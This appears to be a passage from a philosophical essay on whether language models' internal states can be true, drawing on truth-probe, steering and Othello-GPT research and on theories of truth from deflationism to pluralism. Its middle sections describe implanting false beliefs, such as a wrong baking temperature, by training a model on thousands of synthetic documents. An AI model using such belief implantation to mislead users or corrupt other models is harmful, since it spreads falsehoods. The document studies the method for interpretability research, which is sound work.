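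Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut sentences off before their last words, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the model's activations along a truth direction. They compared the change in the probability of "Latvia" with the change for random words of the same length, so that any general disturbance would cancel out. All four directions they tested affected the correct word specifically. Their own probe's direction had the largest effect, nearly three times that of the simplest probe.

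Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best meets the standard of uniformity may therefore have little effect on the model's answers. Vicidomini's results could help explain this. In all 14 small models, at the layer where truth was most readable, the output of attention separated true from false better than the output of the feed-forward network did, though sometimes only narrowly. One layer later, the feed-forward network pushed against the truth direction. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on whether the last sentence was true, so keeping a truth label would rarely help a model predict it.

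Some researchers say that models "know" more than their outputs show. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between a model's vectors for correct and incorrect answers. For each new question, they then chose the answer whose vector lay furthest in the direction of that difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of popular misconceptions, this method chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

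The gap is large, but part of it may come from the comparison. A model can assign high probability to a popular mistake that it would reject if asked. Careful answers may also have recognisable wording, and 50 examples might be enough to learn it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) shows how much wording can matter. Probes recovered the strength of evidence for a medical claim better than the models' stated grades did, but a classifier that only counted words did better still, and adding the activations helped in none of 22 models. Armstrong and colleagues also found that their direction stopped helping when models wrote answers freely. Using it to choose among five written answers gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice and a possible 46.7% with perfect selection.

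Even if activations do contain more information than the outputs reveal, this would strengthen the case for accuracy but weaken the case for use, because information that does not affect what the model writes is not serving as a belief there. Use has the weakest support of the standards so far, mainly because most tests concern questions about truth or the next word of a factual sentence.

### True, accepted or taught

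To train a truth probe, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. But on undisputed matters, being true coincides with being widely accepted and with matching what the model learned from its training text. Herrmann and Levinstein mention properties such as being true and believed by most Westerners, or being accepted by scientists. A direction for any of these would pass the same tests as a direction for truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that researchers assign the labels themselves. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau would not mark the sentence as true or false, so a probe trained to classify it as false is fitted to the researchers' label rather than to a state of the model.

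Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that coherence can exclude these alternatives. They are right about settled facts, but majority belief is not coherent on disputed ones. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. A majority then accepts each claim, but only a minority accepts their conjunction, even though the conjunction of two true claims is always true. Testing a probe on disputed claims and combinations of them could therefore show whether it tracks truth or majority belief, even if nobody knows which claims are true.

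Popular mistakes provide a more direct test, because a direction that meant "widely accepted" should favour the claim about the Great Wall. Armstrong and colleagues took a direction from school science questions, where truth and acceptance coincide, and applied it to TruthfulQA. It improved on the models' own probabilities by 5 to 13 percentage points in the three smaller models, while a direction taken from TruthfulQA itself improved on them by 38 to 45 points. The science direction thus did not simply follow popular opinion, but it was far from reliable where popular opinion and truth differ. The TruthfulQA direction was more reliable, but the researchers had fitted it to examples in which the popular answer was labelled wrong.

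### Implanted falsehoods

Researchers can also separate the properties by teaching a model something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), using claims such as "cakes should bake at 450°F", when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their most successful method was to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the claim was true, and to train Llama-3.3-70B on them together with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They also tried stating the claim in the model's prompt and editing its weights directly.

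A truth probe trained on unrelated general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Since the claims were false and almost nobody accepts them, the probe's label matched what the model had been taught rather than the truth or public opinion.

Putting the claims in the prompt produced nearly the same result, but models that had learned them only in this way often stopped asserting them when challenged. The models trained on documents mostly kept asserting the claims through four rounds of argument with another model, and even when the researchers told them that some of their training had been false. A truth probe can therefore respond to a claim that the model accepts only provisionally, much as it responds to facts about Frodo.

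In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could still separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 facts it had already learned. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 statements and tested it on the one left out. For claims implanted through documents, the result depended on how plausible the claims were.

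| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

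The model might have kept some record that the less plausible claims conflict with its other information. Or the probe may have detected something about the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean disbelief.

The label's meaning depends on what the model does with it. The physics student's beliefs were about quarks, even though they came from a textbook, and it would likewise be a mistake to conclude that the label means "taught". The trained model is wrong about cakes if the label means "true", but right if it means "stated in the training text". When asked for software for a smart oven, models trained on the documents tended to use the false temperature. They also used implanted claims in estimates several steps removed, such as how the law of gravity affects the chance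 of finding planets around other stars. An oven's software should depend on how cakes bake and not on what documents contain, so this behaviour fits "true" better. The behaviour was not always consistent. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

These experiments leave open the alternative that the model labels sentences by whether it represents them as widely accepted, rather than as true. In the documents used for training, cakes bake best at 450°F and bakers agree that they do, so either label would produce the same results. Researchers could test this alternative by training a model on documents in which nearly everyone recommends 450°F but the cakes come out burnt. If the probe then classified "Cakes bake best at 450°F" as false, the label would track what the model represents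 about cakes, and if it classified the sentence as true, the label would track what the model represents about bakers' opinions. Researchers could also reverse the label and ask for the oven software again, which would show whether the model uses the label for anything besides answering questions about truth.

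## Accounts on which the truth of an internal state is not correspondence

A correspondence theorist thinks that if a model has a state with the content that cakes bake best at 350°F, the state is true because of how cakes bake. Deflationists, coherence theorists and pluralists give other accounts of truth. Interpretationists and Frances Egan mainly dispute what gives a state its content, and inferentialists offer new accounts of both truth and content.

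### Deflationism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that one schema covers everything significant about truth:

⟨p⟩ is true if and only if p.

The brackets name a proposition, and any declarative sentence can take the place of p. For a network, the schema implies that if a state has the content that p, the state is true if and only if p. Once we know that the Paris vector has the content that Paris is in France, we only need to check whether Paris is in France to determine whether the vector is true.

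Deflationists deny that truths share an underlying nature. Venezuela's political history explains why it is true that Caracas is its capital, and the physics of the solar system explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun, but nothing explains both. Mammals, by contrast, are all mammals because they share a common descent.

The word "true" is still useful. In an example from Horwich's *Truth* (1998), someone trusts Oscar's judgement about food but doesn't catch his remark that eels are good. They can't yet believe, on his authority, that eels are good, but they can believe that what he said is true. Similarly, "Most of this model's states about cities are true" lets us talk about states that nobody could list.

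Correspondence theorists object that the schema isn't a general account of truth. Each instance concerns a single proposition, and the schema itself isn't a claim because "p" is only a placeholder. Horwich accepts that his theory is an infinite list of instances, but replies that a correspondence theory needs a list too, because it has to specify what it takes for each proposition to be a fact, or what each name refers to. This is a good reply unless someone finds a general explanation of reference, as Field hoped to in 1972.

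Correspondence theorists also insist that the Paris state is true because Paris is in France, and not the other way round. Horwich agrees, since history and geography explain why Paris is in France, and the schema then explains why the proposition is true. Critics answer that if the two sides of the schema are equivalent, either can replace the other, which gives "Paris is in France because Paris is in France" and explains nothing. Deflationists can deny that "because" allows this replacement. A correspondence theorist who rejects a similar replacement in the slingshot argument cannot easily object.

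A more difficult objection to deflationism is that truth seems to explain success. For example, Othello-GPT predicts legal moves because its record of the board is mostly true. Deflationists restate such explanations without the word "true". For the square E6, they say that the state has the content that the disc there belongs to the player about to move, and that the disc does belong to that player. The general explanation is then a list with one such entry for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a label, and "true" only abbreviates the list.

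Philip Kitcher objected in 2002 that such lists miss something systematic, for instance when many successful beliefs all come from one map. Training made the network's states match the squares, and that one fact explains all 192 entries. But a deflationist can accept this explanation too. Horwich allows that a map may resemble a place in structure and denies only that the map's truth consists in the resemblance. Deflationism therefore removes correspondence from the definition of truth but still allows a structural correspondence to explain why a network succeeds.

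### Content from use

The schema doesn't apply to a vector until something has determined the vector's content. Horwich extends it to sentences and other utterances as follows:

If "p" is the correct interpretation of u, then u is true if and only if p.

Interpretation here means translation, adjusted for context, and Horwich takes translation to depend on similarity of use. A word gets its meaning from basic regularities in how people use it, such as accepting "That is blue" when looking at something blue. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* calls such a regularity a basic acceptance property and notes that Horwich means it to be non-intentional, so it doesn't presuppose that the word is about anything. A sentence's meaning comes from how its words are used and combined. Its truth condition follows from that meaning and doesn't explain it.

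Field also became a deflationist about both truth and content. In a review of Field's *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Fumerton reports that Field replaces truth conditions with inferential role and indication relations. Inferential role is roughly what someone infers from a sentence, and indication relations are roughly the reliable correlations between their accepting it and particular circumstances.

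Much of the evidence about networks is of this kind. Probes on Othello-GPT measure what its states indicate, and interventions show how it uses them. A deflationist could translate the state for E6 as "The disc on E6 is mine" because the network uses the state much as a player would use the sentence.

The internal states of language models are harder to translate. Horwich's account relies on acceptance, and the closest thing to it that researchers have found in these models is the truth label. That label has little proven effect outside questions about truth. Field limits the schema to sentences as the speaker now understands them, but nobody understands an activation vector the way they understand their own sentences, so whether the vector is true depends entirely on the translation.

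Fumerton objects that deflationists seem to have nothing to say about how one thing represents another. Words represent by convention, but people can only set up a convention about Paris if they can already think about Paris, so some representation must come before convention. A theory of truth for thoughts therefore needs more than translation. The objection is a little unfair to Field and Horwich, who do appeal to use and indication. But if use and indication are enough to determine the right translation of a vector, a correspondence theorist can adopt them as a theory of content. If they aren't, the deflationist can't specify when the vector is true either.

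### Coherence

On a coherence theory, a state is true if it fits the rest of the system. This may seem to suit a model trained only on text, which can't look at Paris but could perhaps compare its own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence questions whether checking a belief against all of one's other beliefs is any easier than checking it against a fact. Comparing beliefs in pairs wouldn't be enough, because "Ana is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ana" are consistent in pairs but not all together.

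*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* suggests a way to test the theory. Suppose someone replaced every "Apples are red" in a model's training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", and rewrote the cookbooks, botany textbooks and descriptions of still lifes to match. The trained model's state about the colour of apples would fit everything else in the model. A model trained on the original text would have a conflicting state that fitted its own system equally well. If fitting the system were enough for truth, both states would be true, which is impossible because they conflict.

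Coherence theorists often avoid the contradiction by treating each state as true for its own system. But then they can't ask which model is right, even though looking at an apple would answer that question. They might instead test states against a larger system, such as everything people believe, but people can also share a consistent mistake. Some coherence theorists insist that a fully coherent system can't be wrong about the facts. In that case the colour of apples would depend on what people or models believe about it, which is much harder to accept than correspondence.

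Consistency also rules out very little. If ten claims are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent ways to accept or reject them, and only one gets all ten right. For a similar reason, the consistency method of Burns and colleagues could not distinguish a truth label from its reverse.

Slocum and colleagues ran a small version of the apple test when they trained a model on false documents. Their probe could pick out the false law of gravity, which conflicts with a great deal of physics, but not the false claim about Indonesia and BRICS, which conflicted with little that the model had learned. If the probe could pick out the false law because it fit poorly with what the model had learned, coherence is useful evidence of truth in a model whose other information is mostly right. But the claim about Indonesia was still false, so fitting with what a model has learned is not enough to make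 a claim true.

A coherence theory needs an account of content too, since two vectors are only inconsistent if they have contents that can't both be true.

### Inferentialism

Inferentialists hold that a sentence's content is its role in inference. Robert Brandom, who developed the best-known version of this view, starts from inferences that people accept in practice, such as "This is an apple, so it is a fruit". He thinks this inference needs no unstated premise that all apples are fruit. Logical words like "if" just let people state the inferences they already make.

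*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* argues that language models fit this picture better than one on which language represents the world. Models learn such inferences from examples of use, without programmed rules of logic. They also connect words to other words. For example, in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", BERT's attention operation links "it" to "that" and "pig" without involving an actual pig. Finally, as the apple example shows, people control everything that connects a text-only model with the world, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.

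The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact. Brandom identifies names by the inferences they allow. For example, because the morning star is the evening star, one can swap the two names in a sentence and infer either sentence from the other. Models don't identify names by this test. Inferentialism also treats whole propositions as basic, while networks process continuous vectors.

The argument about guarantees requires too much. A person's visual states represent the world even though someone could fit that person with distorting glasses. The apple example even counts against the conclusion. The paper describes the retrained model as likely to "believe" that apples are rainbow-coloured, and that belief is a mistake only if it is about apples.

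An inferentialist could reply that the retrained model means something different by "apple". This reply fits the paper, which denies any sharp line between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and those that reflect facts about the world. But if every inference affects meaning, the model trained on the false law of gravity no longer has our concept of gravity and so doesn't disagree with physicists. It seems much more natural to say that the model is wrong about gravity. An inferentialist could agree by counting only some inferences as part of a word's meaning, but would then need a way to choose them.

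The experiments on encoded facts don't refute inferentialism, because an inferential role is a kind of use. An inferentialist can say that the edit to GPT-J changed the role of "the Eiffel Tower", which is why the model's travel advice changed too. But inferences alone don't explain why a model is right. Llama-2's unit for release dates affects which decade the model names, and this is an internal fact about how the model gets from one state to the next. An explanation of why the model tends to name the correct decade must also include the fact that the unit's activity follows the real dates, even if it does so through text.

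The paper combines inferentialism with a consensus theory of truth. A claim is correct if it conforms to the norms of the people and models in a conversation, and human raters enforce these norms during training. If the raters all think that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that agrees with them is correct under this theory. But the raters would withdraw their ratings as mistaken if they saw a photograph from the Moon without the wall in it, so they must have been trying to match something besides their own agreement. The paper also considers models that train one another without any people, but two such models could agree on almost anything.

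Brandom's own view connects language to the world more than this one does. He holds that a word's content includes the circumstances in which it is right to apply the word, which can include seeing something, and that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. The paper notes that models which process images may fit his view better than text-only models do. A correspondence theorist could accept much of his view as an account of content.

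### Interpretation and behaviour

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of it as a whole assigns to it. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. Lewis looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of a person's behaviour, given their evidence. For Dennett, anything can have beliefs, even a chess program, if treating it as a rational agent is the best way to predict what it will do.

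On this view, when a language model has a belief, the believer is the model. The Paris vector can be true only by playing a part in the model's belief about Paris, so it can't be interpreted alone. But the view is a theory of content, and a correspondence theorist can combine it with correspondence. Interpretation determines that the model believes that Paris is in France, and whether that belief is true depends on where Paris is.

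The assumption that a system is mostly right limits how wrong it can be. The model can still have the false belief about apples because it is right about trees, fruit and colours in general. But if someone swapped "Paris" and "Tokyo" throughout a model's training text, an interpreter could conclude that the model is wrong about nearly everything in both cities, or could translate its "Paris" as "Tokyo" and conclude that it is mostly right. Davidson's principle favours the translation, which seems sensible. However, a theory on which the model inherits the reference of "Paris" from earlier speakers might count the same states as false.

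Interpretationism also gives the same result for Othello-GPT and a network that has the same weights by chance, which theories based on history can't do. But it might give that same result for an enormous table that listed a move for every possible game. The table would behave like the network without keeping any record of the board, so behaviour alone can't show that there is an internal state that could be true.

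Friedman and Duede argue that examining a system's internals isn't enough either. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. A probe that reads a label from one set of sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To do that, researchers have to vary the situation and see what the system does.

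Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which use their own electric fields to locate objects. Researchers had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals resemble communication, while prey produce signals on just a small part of the body. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the whole-body signals had not revealed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can see.

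The experiments with implanted falsehoods support these accounts. Arguing with the model distinguished claims it had only read in its prompt from claims it had learned in training, whereas the truth probe did not.

This is a reason to study behaviour alongside mechanisms, which Friedman and Duede also think are worth studying. But an internal state can still be true or false. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F is false whether a model believes it or merely accepts it.

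### Content as a gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan accepts that representations are real causes of behaviour but regards their content as a gloss that serves a theorist's purposes. In her *Brains Blog* precis of the book, she adds that no special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about, and that the same state could have had a different content or none.

Neuroscientists describe activity in one part of the brain as representing faces, though two dots above a curved line may also cause it. On Egan's view, researchers choose "face" because they want to explain how people recognise faces, not because the activity has that content in itself. If the same is true of networks, no activation vector is true independently of somebody's purposes. Egan's view challenges the idea of a true internal state more directly than interpretationism does, because it leaves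 no single best interpretation of the state.

Researchers' purposes alone don't determine what content a state has. Othello-GPT's states became much easier to read when researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The researchers' interests hadn't changed, so something about the network must have made the new description fit better.

Egan could answer that the network only narrows the possible descriptions of a state, and that a theorist chooses the most convenient of those left. On most boards, "mine" and "a disc that the opponent could still capture" might both fit the evidence. This answer is plausible when no experiment distinguishes the descriptions, but researchers can often find a case that does. For example, a disc in a corner belongs to a player but can't be captured. If the network's predictions about such discs fit only one description, the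 choice no longer depends on convenience.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's combination of real vehicles and pragmatic contents "uneasy bedfellows". Research on neural networks gives a reason for this unease. Nanda and colleagues found the directions for "mine" and "yours" by training a probe on boards with those labels, so they used a proposed content to find the vehicle. If contents are only a gloss, it is surprising that choosing the right one leads to a direction the network uses.

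Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* treats Egan's argument as a challenge to the realist claim that content doesn't simply come from our interpretations, and defends an explanatory role for content. Content does seem to explain something in Othello-GPT. When researchers changed the network's record of the board to show a position that no legal game could produce, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. A list of activities and weights would also predict this, but it wouldn't explain why to expect those moves in particular.

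Even if Egan is right, the board still determines whether a state is true once a theorist has decided to describe it as meaning that the disc on E6 is "mine". But the correspondence theorist would have to give up the claim that the state had a truth condition before anyone described it. The evidence against that claim is weaker for Othello-GPT than for language models, where several contents often fit a state equally well.

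### Pluralism

Pluralists think that truth consists in different things for different subjects. A claim about a city's location might be true by corresponding to a fact, while an ethical claim might be true by fitting a coherent moral outlook, or because its justification would survive any further inquiry. Crispin Wright introduced the modern view in 1992, and Michael Lynch later developed another version. Both think that the word "true" has a single meaning. In Lynch's version, truth is a single role that different properties can fill, much as either a spring or a battery can power a clock.

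A chatbot deals with geography, arithmetic and ethics in the same conversation, so if pluralism about truth is right, its true internal states wouldn't all be true in the same way. A state that represents "Paris is in France" might be true because it corresponds to a fact, while one that represents "37 + 15 = 52" might be true because the equation follows from the rules of arithmetic.

Truth directions show how a model sorts sentences, not what makes the sentences true. Ying and colleagues' finding that models have both general and specific truth directions therefore does not establish pluralism, although it seems to fit it well. A model could use one label for several kinds of truth, or several labels for one kind. For example, the general direction marked Frodo's fictional journey to Mordor as true.

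Mixed claims are a problem for pluralists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is that immoral acts happen in space and time, which concerns both ethics and the physical world. It isn't clear which property would make this true. The same problem arises when a model infers from "Stealing is wrong" and "Ben stole a car" that Ben did something wrong. The inference is good because it can't lead from truths to a falsehood, so all three claims must be able to share some kind of truth. Pluralists can say that the claims share the general role of truth, but then they have to explain how properties as different as correspondence and coherence can both fill that role.

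A correspondence theorist can explain part of the appeal of pluralism by differences in how states get their content. A state can't carry information about 37 + 15 the way it can about a disc, because the sum never varies. An arithmetical state therefore probably gets its content from its role in calculation, as an inferentialist would expect. But it doesn't follow that its truth is of a different kind. A state with the content that 37 + 15 = 52 is true if and only if 37 + 15 = 52, as the schema requires, and people who believe in mathematical facts can add that the state corresponds to one.

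Errors by the raters who trained a model are harder to establish in ethics than in geography or arithmetic, where an atlas or a calculation can reveal them. If all the raters approve of an unjust answer, only moral argument can correct them, and people disagree about whether such argument discovers facts or only makes moral views more coherent. A model's ethical states could be true by correspondence only if moral facts exist, and no probe can show whether they do.
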